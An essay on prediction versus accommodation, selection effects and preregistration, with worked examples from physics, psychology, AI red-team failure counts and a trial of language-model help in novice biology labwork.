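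The example assumes that every draw has the same chance of being black and that no draw affects another. Mixing the tickets well between draws gives us a reason to believe this, but the count of 620 does not. If the first 620 tickets had all been black and the next 380 white, the estimate would still be 62%, but nobody would believe the assumption any longer. The urn example therefore refutes the claim that evidence *never* supports a hypothesis built to fit it, but it does not show that such evidence supports the model behind the hypothesis.

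Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds that the null support thesis has an absurd consequence. Suppose a theory has predicted a hundred results correctly, and scientists adjust it to fit one more while keeping its fit with the others. They have built the new version to fit all 101 results. The thesis therefore implies that the new version has no support, while the old version, which gets one result wrong or leaves it out, remains well supported.

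### Fixing a parameter and testing a theory

John Worrall's account of prediction centers on the kind of background assumption that the urn requires. He divides a theory into a core and its free parameters, the quantities the core leaves open. The core of the nineteenth-century wave theory is the claim that light is a regular disturbance in an elastic medium. The wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp is a free parameter.

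Physicists can find that wavelength by passing the light through two narrow slits, which produces alternating light and dark bands on a screen. The distance between neighbouring bright bands is the wavelength times the distance to the screen, divided by the gap between the slits. If the gap is 0.5 mm, the screen is 1 metre away and the bright bands are 1.18 mm apart, the wavelength is 0.00059 mm. Worrall holds that this measurement supports the wave theory with that wavelength only if something else supports the wave theory. A different band spacing would have given a different wavelength without changing the core of the theory.

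Once physicists have measured the wavelength, they can't adjust it to suit the next experiment. If they shine the same light through a single slit 0.1 mm wide, the first dark band should lie 5.9 mm from the centre of the screen. Finding it there supports both the specific version of the theory and its core. Other predictions follow from the core without any measured wavelength. For example, Augustin Fresnel's wave theory predicted a bright spot in the middle of a small disc's shadow, and experimenters found one.

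In *Objectivity in Confirmation Post Hoc Monsters and Novel Predictions*, Votsis quotes Worrall's reason for this strictness, which is that people can build any core idea into a system that has the right consequences. A creationist can say that God created the rocks with the fossils already in them. If fitting the evidence were enough, the fossils would support that story as much as they support evolution.

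However, the wave theory could not have fitted just any pattern on the screen, because no wavelength would have produced a single bright patch or randomly scattered bands. The distance between the bands fixed the wavelength, but the theory could still have been wrong about their regularity. *Introduction* (Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, 2014) describes Schurz's restriction that an outcome cannot confirm a general theory if scientists could have adjusted the theory to fit every possible outcome. Under this restriction, one feature of a photograph of the bands can fix a parameter while another tests the core of the theory.

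### Maher's coin tosses

Worrall compares theories with data. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, also considers the method that produced the theory. He imagines a person, the accommodator, who watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, with no visible pattern in the results, then reports those results and predicts heads for the hundredth toss. Another person, the predictor, writes down 100 results before the first toss, also with heads for the hundredth, and the first 99 turn out exactly as written. Most people give heads on the hundredth toss a probability of about a half in the accommodator's case and close to 1 in the predictor's.

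Let E be the first 99 results, and H the claim that consists of E plus heads on the hundredth toss. M_H means that the person's method produced H, and O means that the method had E to work from. Maher's predictivist thesis is then

P(H | M_H, E, not-O) > P(H | M_H, E, O).

H is more probable if the person produced it without knowing E than if they knew E. To calculate the two probabilities, Maher makes the simplifying assumption that a method is either perfectly reliable or no better than guessing. Suppose we initially think the person's method has a one-in-a-million chance of being reliable.

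The accommodator would have got the first 99 results right whether or not the method was reliable, so the chance that it is reliable stays at one in a million. The probability of H is therefore 0.000001 plus half of 0.999999, or 0.5000005. The predictor would certainly have got all 99 results right with a reliable method, but only once in 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) attempts by guessing. The odds that the predictor's method is reliable are now about 6 × 10²³ to one, so H is almost certain.

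With the same prior, far fewer successes would be convincing:

| Correct predictions in a row | Probability that the method is reliable | Probability that the next call is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.5000005 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

The successes are evidence that the predictor has some way of foreseeing the tosses, even if we don't know what it is. The accommodator's 99 correct results are evidence only that the accommodator can read the recorded tosses. The calculation assumes that we didn't choose the predictor from a large group because of those successes. If a million people each guessed 20 tosses, at least one would more likely than not get all 20 right by luck.

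Maher notes that the inequality fails if we already know that the predictor is guessing, because the 99 successes were then luck and the next call has a probability of a half of being right. It can also fail if the choice between the two experiments carries information. For example, an experimenter who knows all the results in advance might ask for predictions only when the hundredth toss was tails. Being asked to predict would then be evidence against heads.

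Maher's historical example is the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, who in 1871 published a table of 62 elements and described three undiscovered ones that would fill gaps in its pattern. Chemists had been sceptical about looking for such patterns. When John Newlands presented one in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried arranging the elements in alphabetical order. Confidence in Mendeleev's remaining predictions rose sharply after chemists found gallium, and then scandium, with the properties he had described. Maher argues that an increase from 62 elements to 64 is too small to explain the rise, so chemists must have been impressed that Mendeleev had predicted the two new ones.

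Historians disagree about that. As Douglas and Magnus point out, Mendeleev's table also fitted well-known chemical facts elegantly, and it is hard to tell which achievement persuaded his contemporaries. The coin case doesn't depend on the history, but it would matter less if scientists rarely reasoned that way.

Popper denied that how a hypothesis arose can bear on whether to accept it, but if Maher is right, it can. Worrall resists this conclusion in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), where he finds that the order of theory and evidence doesn't matter in any scientifically significant way on Maher's account.

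Marc Lange varied the example to show that we don't trust the predictor more because of the order in which hypothesis and evidence came. In his version, the first 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails, and both people expect the pattern to continue. The accommodator's next call now seems about as trustworthy as the predictor's. In Maher's sequence, each result gives no apparent reason to expect the next, so Lange calls the list an arbitrary conjunction. There, the predictor's success suggests that something we have not noticed connects the results. In Lange's sequence, we can already see a pattern, so we don't need the predictor's success as evidence of one.

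Maher and Lange both defend weak predictivism, the view that prediction is a sign of some other virtue, such as a reliable method or a unified theory. Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself. Dellsén notes that strong predictivism has attracted wide criticism because it gives a rather mysterious importance to how a hypothesis came about.

### Overfitting

Accommodation can also be a warning sign. Suppose a spring stretches 2 cm for every kilogram hung from it. A student hangs weights of 1 to 5 kg and reads 2.5, 3.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 10.5 cm, alternately half a centimetre too high and too low. The best straight line misses each reading by 0.4 or 0.6 cm, while a curve with terms up to the fourth power of the weight passes through all five exactly. At 6 kg, where the true stretch is 12 cm, the line predicts 12.1 cm and the curve predicts 27.5 cm.

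The curve overfits the data, meaning it fits the errors in the readings as well as the behaviour of the spring. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting. They compare two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. If we know nothing else about the theories, Penny's success is evidence that she has not overfitted, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

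If we can examine both theories, we may be able to check for overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober use a criterion that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. It scores a model as

log Pr(data | best-fitting curve in the model) − k,

where the logarithm is natural and k is the number of adjustable parameters. If the student's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the exact curve gains 2.4 over the straight line for its better fit. But it has five parameters to the line's two, so it loses 3, and the line wins by 0.6. (With only five readings the criterion is rough.) Once we have such scores for Penny's and Annie's theories, Hitchcock and Sober see no further value in knowing who predicted what.

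The spring example also depends on the errors being random and the underlying relation being fairly smooth. *Model Selection* argues that an appeal to simplicity is a stand-in for background facts of this kind, and that no universal principle favours simple hypotheses. Some complex machine learning models fit noisy training data exactly and still predict new data well, which is awkward for anyone who thinks there is such a principle. *What is overfitting* (2021) points out that this is puzzling only if one expects simpler models to generalise better. In such cases, predicting unused data, as Penny does, is a better check than counting parameters.

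Douglas and Magnus observe that the argument covers the step from raw readings to a regularity, such as how far a spring stretches, but not the step to a theory that explains the regularity. Peter Lipton made a similar argument about theories that doesn't require counting parameters. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, some defenders of phlogiston proposed that it had negative weight. That saved the theory, but nobody had any other reason to believe in negative weight. Lipton thought that scientists trying to accommodate a result are tempted to fudge their theories like this and are poor judges of whether they have done so. Someone who predicts a result can't have fudged the theory to fit it.

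### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks we should ask how severe the test was. A severe test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. As Votsis and colleagues summarise Mayo's requirement, evidence used to construct a hypothesis can still support it, but the evidence must fit the hypothesis, and the rule of construction must be very unlikely to produce so good a fit if the hypothesis is false.

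Giere argues that a hypothesis built from data will fit "no matter what". Mayo finds this ambiguous, since it could mean "whatever the data are" or "whether or not the hypothesis is true". If a teacher adds up a class's test scores and divides by the number of students, the resulting average fits the scores, whatever they are. But a false average would not fit, because correct arithmetic cannot give 1,250 if the true average is 1,200. The data therefore test the teacher's hypothesis as severely as possible, even though it was built entirely from them.

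Other hypotheses built to fit the data fail the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations would probably appear even if none of the experiences had any effect. An investigator who proposed hypotheses to match those correlations would not have tested the hypotheses severely. Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo defines severity differently for the infant study and the test scores. Mayo replies that both definitions express a single idea.

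Scientists can disagree about which kind of case they are in. During the eclipse of 1919, British expeditions measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight, which Einstein had predicted would be 1.75 arcseconds. Two sets of photographs supported him, but a third, from Sobral in Brazil, did not. The astronomers discarded the third set, arguing that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. Mayo defends them because evidence of a damaged mirror can support their explanation severely, even though they devised it to account for an unwelcome result. Robert Hudson argues that there were legitimate reasons to doubt that the mirror was at fault. The result's conflict with Einstein's prediction could not by itself show that the mirror was distorted, because the same result from a sound mirror would have conflicted just as much.

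### The problem of old evidence

Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, have a simple reason for thinking that the order of hypothesis and evidence does not matter in itself. By Bayes's theorem,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

None of these terms contains a date, but Bayesians can still learn something from whether the hypothesis or the evidence came first. Maher points out that the total evidence may include both E and the fact that somebody predicted it. His coin case is a Bayesian calculation of how much that fact adds to the support for the hypothesis.

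In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out an embarrassing consequence of the theorem. If scientists are already certain of E, then P(E) and P(E | H) are both 1. The theorem then reduces to P(H | E) = P(H), so E cannot support H. This is the problem of old evidence. It is broader than the null support thesis, because it applies to everything scientists already know, whether or not they used it to build the hypothesis. Every astronomer in 1915 knew about Mercury's orbit, so by this reasoning it gave no support to Einstein's theory.

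Howson's solution is to use the probabilities scientists would have had if they had not known E. Suppose they would have given Einstein's theory a probability of 0.1, and Mercury's observed orbit a probability of 0.05 if the theory was false. The theory implies the orbit, so the probability of the orbit would have been 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.145. Dividing 0.1 by 0.145 gives the theory a probability of about 0.69, so the orbit supports it strongly.

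We cannot always tell what those probabilities would have been. Einstein could have proposed his theory without knowing about Mercury, so we can at least imagine how plausible it would have seemed. But Dufay would not have thought of two electricities if his gold leaf had not moved towards the copal. To work out how strongly that movement supported his hypothesis, we have to give a probability to an idea that nobody would have had without the movement.

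### When accommodation is safer

Most of this dispute concerns whether accommodation is worse than prediction or just as good. Dellsén argues that accommodation is better in one respect, because the data are less likely to be fraudulent. Scientists who have announced a prediction have a motive to make the data agree with it. Those who don't yet have a hypothesis can't doctor the data to fit one, and they don't need to, because they can fit the hypothesis to whatever they find.

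The fraud need not be deliberate. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he believed he could detect by a slight brightening of electric sparks. More than 40 French scientists reported seeing the effect too, but N-rays do not exist. Andrew Wakefield's study of the MMR vaccine and autism was a worse case. He claimed that eight of twelve children had shown symptoms within three days of vaccination, when only one had.

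Dellsén uses a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey to calculate how doubts about data affect a hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 if the reported data are accurate and 0.2 if they are not. If we are 95% sure that accommodated data are accurate, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.77. If we are only 85% sure that predicted data are accurate, the same calculation gives 0.71.

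Dellsén does not claim that accommodation is better overall. Prediction may still be evidence of a reliable method, and in Maher's coin case that evidence would far outweigh a difference of six percentage points. Accommodation's advantage also shrinks when the people who collect the data have no stake in the hypothesis or do not know what it is. It matters more in a politically contested field like climate science. Climate modellers adjust some parameters to fit existing records, and even a hostile critic cannot plausibly say that someone faked those records to suit a model built later.

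### Using the same data twice

Since the null support thesis fails, no general rule forbids using data twice. Scientists can use data to fix a quantity within a model that they have other reasons to trust. They can also test the model against any feature of the data that could still have conflicted with it after their adjustments. But they should not treat a fit as support if their search would probably have found an equally good one whatever the truth was.

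The tester who noticed that two of ten poems got past the chatbot could use those poems as Howson used the tickets. But the tester noticed them because two had succeeded. If the tester had instead planned to try a representative set of poems, two successes in ten would be a fair but imprecise estimate of how often poems succeed, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%.

Mayo would say that the poems have not severely tested the hypothesis, because a search through enough features of the transcripts would probably have found something equally striking. A Bayesian could accept the likelihood ratio of about 47 in the hypothesis's favour and still doubt that poems matter. If the odds against the hypothesis were 500 to one before the tester saw the transcripts, they are still more than ten to one. Mayo and the Bayesian therefore have different reasons to ask for new poems.

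## What goes wrong when the same data suggest and test a claim?

When people report a result because it stood out among many, as the tester did with the poems, they introduce a distortion called a selection effect. Nobody can say how large it is for the poems, because the tester could have noticed an unknown number of other features in the transcripts. The size of the effect is easier to calculate when the tester chooses from a fixed list.

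### The worst of twenty

Suppose a tester sorts harmful requests into 20 categories, such as forgery, fraud and stalking, and sends a model 100 prompts in each. Unknown to the tester, the model fails on 2% of requests in every category. The probability of exactly k failures in a category is

C(100, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 100. This gives 13.3% for no failures, 27.1% for one, 27.3% for two, 18.2% for three and 9.0% for four. These add up to 94.9%, which leaves 5.1% for five or more.

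A tester who names forgery beforehand and raises the alarm at five failures will therefore raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. Another tester waits for all the results and picks the category with the most failures. This tester avoids a false alarm only if all 20 categories stay below five failures, which has a probability of 0.949^20, or about 35%. The other 65% of the time, the worst category shows five or more failures, although its underlying failure rate is no higher than the rest.

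| Failures in 100 prompts | Category named beforehand | Worst of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% | 95% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 65% |
| 6 or more | 1.5% | 27% |
| 7 or more | 0.4% | 8% |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 2% |

The worst category has about five failures on average. If the tester sends 100 fresh prompts in that category, they will see two failures on average, because the category's true failure rate is 2%. The other three failures in the first round were due to chance, and the tester chose the category because it had the most failures. If the developers retrain the model between the two rounds, they will probably credit the retraining with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

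The tester can still use the first round to choose which category to test again. If one category had a true failure rate of 8% and the other nineteen had a rate of 2%, the bad one would have more failures than any other in about four out of five first rounds. A second round of 100 prompts from that category would then produce five or more failures about 91% of the time, compared with 5% for a category with the 2% rate.

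### Tukey and de Groot

John Tukey thought statisticians had neglected this kind of looking. In *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory* (1980), he wrote that finding the question is often more important than finding the answer, and that ideas come from earlier exploration more often than from flashes of inspiration. *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science* (2018) quotes his definition of exploratory data analysis as an attitude, a flexibility and some graph paper. He wanted the graph paper because he considered the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated", a line quoted in *Tukey quote I half-remembered*. A tester who plots failures against prompt length may see a pattern that none of the twenty categories could have revealed.

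For Tukey, confirmatory analysis starts from an important question and requires careful planning. Researchers should randomise where they can and avoid asking many questions at once. They can then test what they found by exploring on new data.

Sometimes there are no new data to test a claim on, and Tukey called work under these conditions "uncomfortable science". The usual example is Bode's law, an eighteenth-century formula for the distances of the planets from the sun. Taking the earth's distance as 1, it puts Mercury at 0.4 and the others at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This gives 0.7 for Venus, 1.0 for the earth, 1.6 for Mars, 2.8 for a gap with no known planet, 5.2 for Jupiter and 10 for Saturn. Astronomers had adjusted the formula until it fitted the six known planets, so its agreement with them was no surprise. They later found Uranus at 19.2, where the formula gave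 19.6, and the asteroid Ceres in the gap. But Neptune lies at 30, and the formula gave 38.8. The sun has no other known planets to test the formula on, so a better test would have to use planets around other stars.

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had taken a stricter position in 1956, in an article that appeared in English as De Groot (2014), *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research*. Rolf Zwaan, the journal editor who accepted the translation, summarises the argument in *Back to the Future* (2014). Researchers who explore their material try one analysis after another and keep those that look interesting, so they pick up accidental patterns along with real ones. De Groot allowed them to run statistical tests, provided they realised that such tests "do not have evidential impact".

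We could work out that the tester's 5% was really 65% only because we knew that there were 20 categories. But de Groot's explorers decide what to compare as they go along, and might have decided differently if the data had looked different. Zwaan mentions that de Groot explained the problem with a die. The chance of a six on a single roll is one in six, and the chance of at least one six in ten rolls is 84%. If nobody counted the rolls, we learn almost nothing from a six about whether the die is fair.

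De Groot also distrusted people who called their work exploratory after the fact. A profile of him in The Low Countries (2024) quotes his complaint that "exploration" is too often a euphemism for what began as a hypothesis test and was badly carried out. In *Means to valuable exploration*, Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues (2023) similarly criticize researchers who hide steps of their analysis so that the results appear to confirm a claim. They see great value in openly reported exploration.

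The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks Tukey's two kinds of analysis have more in common than this suggests. In *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing* (2025), he argues that a graph and a significance test both check a model. The tester who plots the twenty counts is comparing them with an expectation, perhaps only that they should be roughly equal. She could make it explicit by simulating twenty categories that all fail 2% of the time and drawing the same plot for each simulation. Most of those plots would contain a category with five or more failures, so the one in the real plot would no longer look odd. Gelman's point is about what the two activities are, though, and the tester still has to know what to simulate, including how the real category came to attract attention.

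### A bump at 750 GeV

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, face the twenty-category problem on a larger scale. They can find a new particle by looking for pairs of photons produced when it decays. The photons' combined energy reveals the particle's mass, so a new particle would appear as a bump in a graph that otherwise falls smoothly. Nobody knows beforehand where the bump would be. In December 2015, physicists using two separate detectors, ATLAS and CMS, announced a bump near 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs boson.

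Particle physicists give two figures for such a bump. The local significance measures how improbable the bump would be at that mass and width if there were no new particle. The global significance measures how improbable it would be to find a bump that striking anywhere in the range they searched. They express both in standard deviations, or sigma, and a larger number means a less probable result.

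*Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016) reports a local significance of 3.9 sigma and a global significance of 2.1 sigma for the ATLAS bump. To get the global figure, the physicists simulated many experiments in which no new particle existed. In each simulation, they searched every mass from 200 to 2,000 GeV, and widths up to 10% of the mass, for the most striking bump. They then checked how often it was at least as striking as the real one. ATLAS's *High-mass di-photon resonances* (2016) gives the corresponding chances of such a bump appearing without a new particle as about 1 in 10,000 locally and 1 in 50 globally, so the physicists had in effect looked in about 200 places.

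The CMS Collaboration (2016), in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions*, reported a bump with a significance of 3.4 sigma locally and 1.6 sigma after allowing for the search. Its physicists had decided which photons to count before they looked at the data in the search region, so they could not have chosen their criteria to produce a bump. One could still appear by chance, but because they had fixed the criteria in advance, they knew what they had searched and could correct for it.

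Many theorists were more impressed than the global figures warranted. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) put the combined global significance above 3 sigma and called it "strong evidence for new physics". There was some reason for optimism, because the CMS data could test the one mass suggested by the ATLAS data, much as fresh prompts can test one category, and CMS had a bump there too. By August 2016 physicists had posted about 500 papers trying to explain the particle, according to Commissariat's *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (2016). But Physics Today's *Prospective particle disappears in new LHC data* reports that some physicists had warned in December 2015 that a fluctuation somewhere in such a wide range of masses would be unsurprising.

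The warning was right. ATLAS collected about four times as much data in 2016 as in 2015 and found no large excess at 750 GeV. In Scientific American's *Hope for a New Particle Fizzles at the LHC*, the ATLAS spokesperson, Dave Charlton, called it "a bit surprising" that both detectors had shown the fluctuation. CMS found nothing at 750 GeV either. *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016) reports that CMS's largest new bump, at 620 GeV, had a local significance of up to 2.7 sigma. That fell to less than 1 sigma after allowing for how many possible signals CMS had searched for.

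Even the global figure depends on what counts as the search. The 1 in 50 chance covers the masses and widths in one analysis, but ATLAS physicists run many analyses and say that some are guaranteed to show excesses by chance. Physicists require 5 sigma, or about 1 in 3.5 million, before they claim a discovery, which leaves a margin for searches that the global figure omits. They still publish both the local and global figures. *Search for a narrow resonance with a mass between 10 and 70 GeV* (2026) reports a CMS bump at 13.6 GeV with a local significance of 3.5 sigma and a global significance of 1.9 sigma.

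### The case for preregistration

The physicists could simulate their search because they had written it down. Most psychologists before about 2012 had no such record. De Groot had recommended one in 1956, and Wagenmakers and colleagues took up the idea in their *Agenda*. They demonstrated it by testing the psychologist Daryl Bem's claim that people can sense future events, publishing their analysis plan before they collected any data. Their results favoured the hypothesis that people cannot.

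In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) argued that even honest researchers need preregistration. They distinguish prediction from "postdiction", explaining results after seeing them. Once people know a result, they tend to believe they expected it, and a researcher who has tried several analyses can easily remember the successful one as the obvious choice. With a dated plan, researchers don't have to rely on memory. Nosek and colleagues consider postdiction essential to discovery, but they want readers to be able to tell it apart from prediction.

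Unlike ordinary preregistration, which restrains only the authors, a registered report also stops editors from choosing articles by their results. Reviewers assess the question and the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the article whatever the result.

### Does preregistration work?

If selection effects fill journals with false successes, registered reports should contain fewer successes. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 registered reports they could find in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis in each article was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

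The gap is large, but the two groups differed in other ways. Of the registered reports, 41 were replications, which researchers often undertake because they doubt the original result. Even among the 30 that were not replications, only half supported their first hypothesis. Researchers may also choose the registered format for riskier hypotheses, because they know the journal will publish the result even if the hypothesis fails. And since registered reports restrain both authors and editors, we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gap each caused.

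Newer comparisons suggest that a dated plan alone achieves less. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker and colleagues, 2024) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a calculation of the sample size they needed, but they did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test results from randomised trials in leading economics journals, looking for an excess of results just past the threshold for significance. Such an excess suggests that authors adjusted their analyses to cross the threshold. Preregistration alone made no meaningful difference, but the excess was significantly smaller in trials whose authors had also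 registered a complete analysis plan.

This may be partly because many researchers register vague plans or depart from them. In a 2023 study, van den Akker and colleagues compared 459 preregistrations in psychology with the resulting articles. More than half of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, and more than half included an unregistered one. Readers can discover this only by comparing the two documents, and few do.

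In a well-known study of preregistration, large samples and open methods, Protzko and colleagues (2023) had four laboratories use these practices to produce four new findings each, which all four laboratories then tried to replicate. They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, and that the replicated effects were on average 97% as large as the originals. The study had no comparison group of findings from researchers who had worked in the ordinary way, so it could not show that these practices had made the findings so replicable.

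Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then used a dated record to show that Protzko and colleagues had not preregistered the analysis behind their main claim, which was about preregistration, although the article said they had. The project was originally meant to test whether effects shrink as scientists repeat an experiment. The journal retracted the article in September 2024, citing, among other things, concerns that the team had chosen outcomes and analyses after seeing the data. The individual replications may still be sound.

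None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to preregister, so careful researchers may just be more willing to do it. The evidence is strongest for detailed plans and registered reports, and weak for brief registry entries.

### What critics of preregistration object to

In *The Case for Formal Methodology in Scientific Reform* (2021), Devezer, Navarro and colleagues dispute the statistical premise, arguing that using data twice does not in itself invalidate an inference, provided the second analysis properly accounts for the first. In the table of twenty categories, for example, eight failures in the worst category would be good evidence against a uniform failure rate of 2%, even though the same prompts had drawn attention to that category.

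They also argue that preregistration cannot make a bad analysis valid. Suppose the tester registers a test of 100 forgery prompts, but these are ten prompts in ten wordings each, and all the wordings of a prompt succeed or fail together. Failures then come in tens, so the chance of a false alarm is the chance that at least one of the ten prompts fails. That chance is 18% rather than 5%, even if the tester follows the plan exactly.

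Defenders can accept both points and reply that, to correct for using data twice, an analyst must know how the first use led to the second, and that researchers who kept no record usually cannot reconstruct this. Preregistration is one way to keep such a record, and readers can check a registered plan for mistakes such as the ten wordings.

*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) raises a different worry, that a dated prediction can make a weak theory look well tested. Someone might predict that poems will get past a chatbot more often because unusual language distracts it. If poems got through less often, the same person could say that unusual language makes the chatbot more cautious. A preregistered experiment could show that poems have an effect without supporting either explanation.

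Preregistration does not repair such a theory, but the experiment would still show whether poems get through more often, and a company may need to know that before anyone can explain it. Even with a better theory, readers would not know how many features the researcher had tried before settling on poems. *Error control* quotes Mayo's warning that cherry-picking and other selection effects "wreak havoc with a method's error probabilities", so that findings can easily escape a severe test.

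Rubin and Donkin go further and argue that exploratory tests can be more persuasive than confirmatory ones. They define an exploratory test, in a passage Gelman quotes in *Exploratory and confirmatory data analysis* (2022), as an unplanned test of a hypothesis formed after the fact. They argue that researchers who have publicly committed themselves to a prediction may be reluctant to give it up and have a motive to tamper with the data, which is also Dellsén's argument for accommodation. Researchers who explore can compare several explanations and adopt the best, abandon a plan that no longer suits the data, and take up analyses that reviewers suggest.

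These are real advantages, but the risk of error depends on what the 5% false-positive rate refers to. Rubin has argued elsewhere that a researcher who makes separate claims about separate hypotheses need not correct for the number of tests. If a thousand testers each run the twenty-category test on a model that fails 2% of the time in every category, they carry out 20,000 tests, and about 5% of these are false alarms, as calculated. But if each tester reports only the worst category, and only when it shows at least five failures, there will be about 650 reports, all of them false alarms. Rubin's argument therefore works for a researcher who reports all twenty results, but a reader who sees only one needs to know about the other nineteen.

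### A trial with a null result and a hopeful estimate

A recent trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, contains both kinds of analysis. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused to make a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants worked on five tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without human guidance and using harmless materials. The models were the leading ones at the time, but newer models have since surpassed them.

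Hong and colleagues preregistered their primary endpoint, the trial's main outcome measure, as completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues had departed from their plans in some ways. So few people succeeded that the significance test they had registered became unreliable, and they replaced it with one suited to small numbers. They also lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original, because they could not supply participants with enough material. Rubin and Donkin would point out that following the original plan would have been worse. Hong and colleagues made these changes before they learned which results belonged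 to which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour either group.

This null result gives no evidence that language models help beginners complete the sequence, but it does not rule out that they do. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, a difference of 21.6 percentage points. The results are hard to reconcile with a difference that large, since a standard calculation puts the true difference between a loss of about 10 points and a gain of about 7. But with so few successes, the confidence interval for the ratio still includes a doubling of the success rate.

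After finding that low completion rates had left their planned tests with little power, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that language models help at all.

The estimate is more reliable than one for the worst of twenty categories, because Hong and colleagues did not pick the task with the largest effect. They compared four versions of the model and chose the one that best predicted data not used to fit it, and the others gave broadly similar overall estimates. But they chose to combine the tasks after the planned analysis had proved uninformative, and we don't know what they would have tried next if this had been uninformative too. The interval also includes 1, the value for no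 effect. A modest benefit is a reasonable guess, and a benefit much larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely if the model's assumptions hold.

Whether the results for individual tasks need correcting for multiple tests depends on the claim. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks separately, reasoning that each requires a distinct skill. That is reasonable if the claim is about growing cells and they would have made it whatever happened in the other tasks. If the claim is that language models help with something, four independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time.

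The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the language-model group than in the comparison group. This would be overwhelming evidence if the steps were independent, but someone who gets stuck at the start of a task also fails every later step. A few more people making a good start could therefore produce most of the pattern. The pattern does suggest that, before the next trial, researchers could register how far each participant gets as an outcome.

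A new trial with the same primary endpoint would have to be far larger. It would need about 1,800 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase from a success rate of 6.6%.

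## Which statistical designs let one study both explore and confirm?

Several designs let researchers look at their data, choose a claim because of what they saw, and still test it with a known false-positive rate. The designs differ in what researchers must decide beforehand and in how much evidence they use up. Some can fix the twenty-category example, in which a tester with 2,000 prompts picked the worst category and raised a false alarm 65% of the time. A fixed test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time and have a good chance of finding one category with a true failure rate of 8% among nineteen others at 2%.

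### Splitting the data

The simplest repair is to choose a category with some of the prompts and test it with the rest. The tester sends 50 prompts in each category, studies the replies in any way that seems useful, and picks the category that looks worst. The remaining 1,000 prompts all go to that category. If its true failure rate is 2%, it will fail 20 times on average in this second round, and 29 times or more only about 3% of the time. The tester therefore raises the alarm at 29 failures. (A threshold of 28 would give slightly more than 5%.)

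The guarantee holds however the tester chose the category, provided the new prompts are independent of the old ones and of each other. The drawback is that the tester chooses less reliably. With 50 prompts per category, a tester who breaks ties at random picks the 8% category only about 62% of the time. When the choice is right, the second round produces about 80 failures, far more evidence than the tester needs. A better design sends 250 prompts to each of the four worst categories and raises the alarm if any category produces 12 or more failures. This keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most about 2% and raises the chance of catching the 8% category to about 84%.

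*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) notes that geneticists customarily split their data, using one group of people to find promising regions of the genome and another to confirm them. But researchers can't always split data into independent parts, for example when they have a single time series. Splitting also wastes evidence, because the test ignores everything in the first part, including information that didn't affect the choice of what to test.

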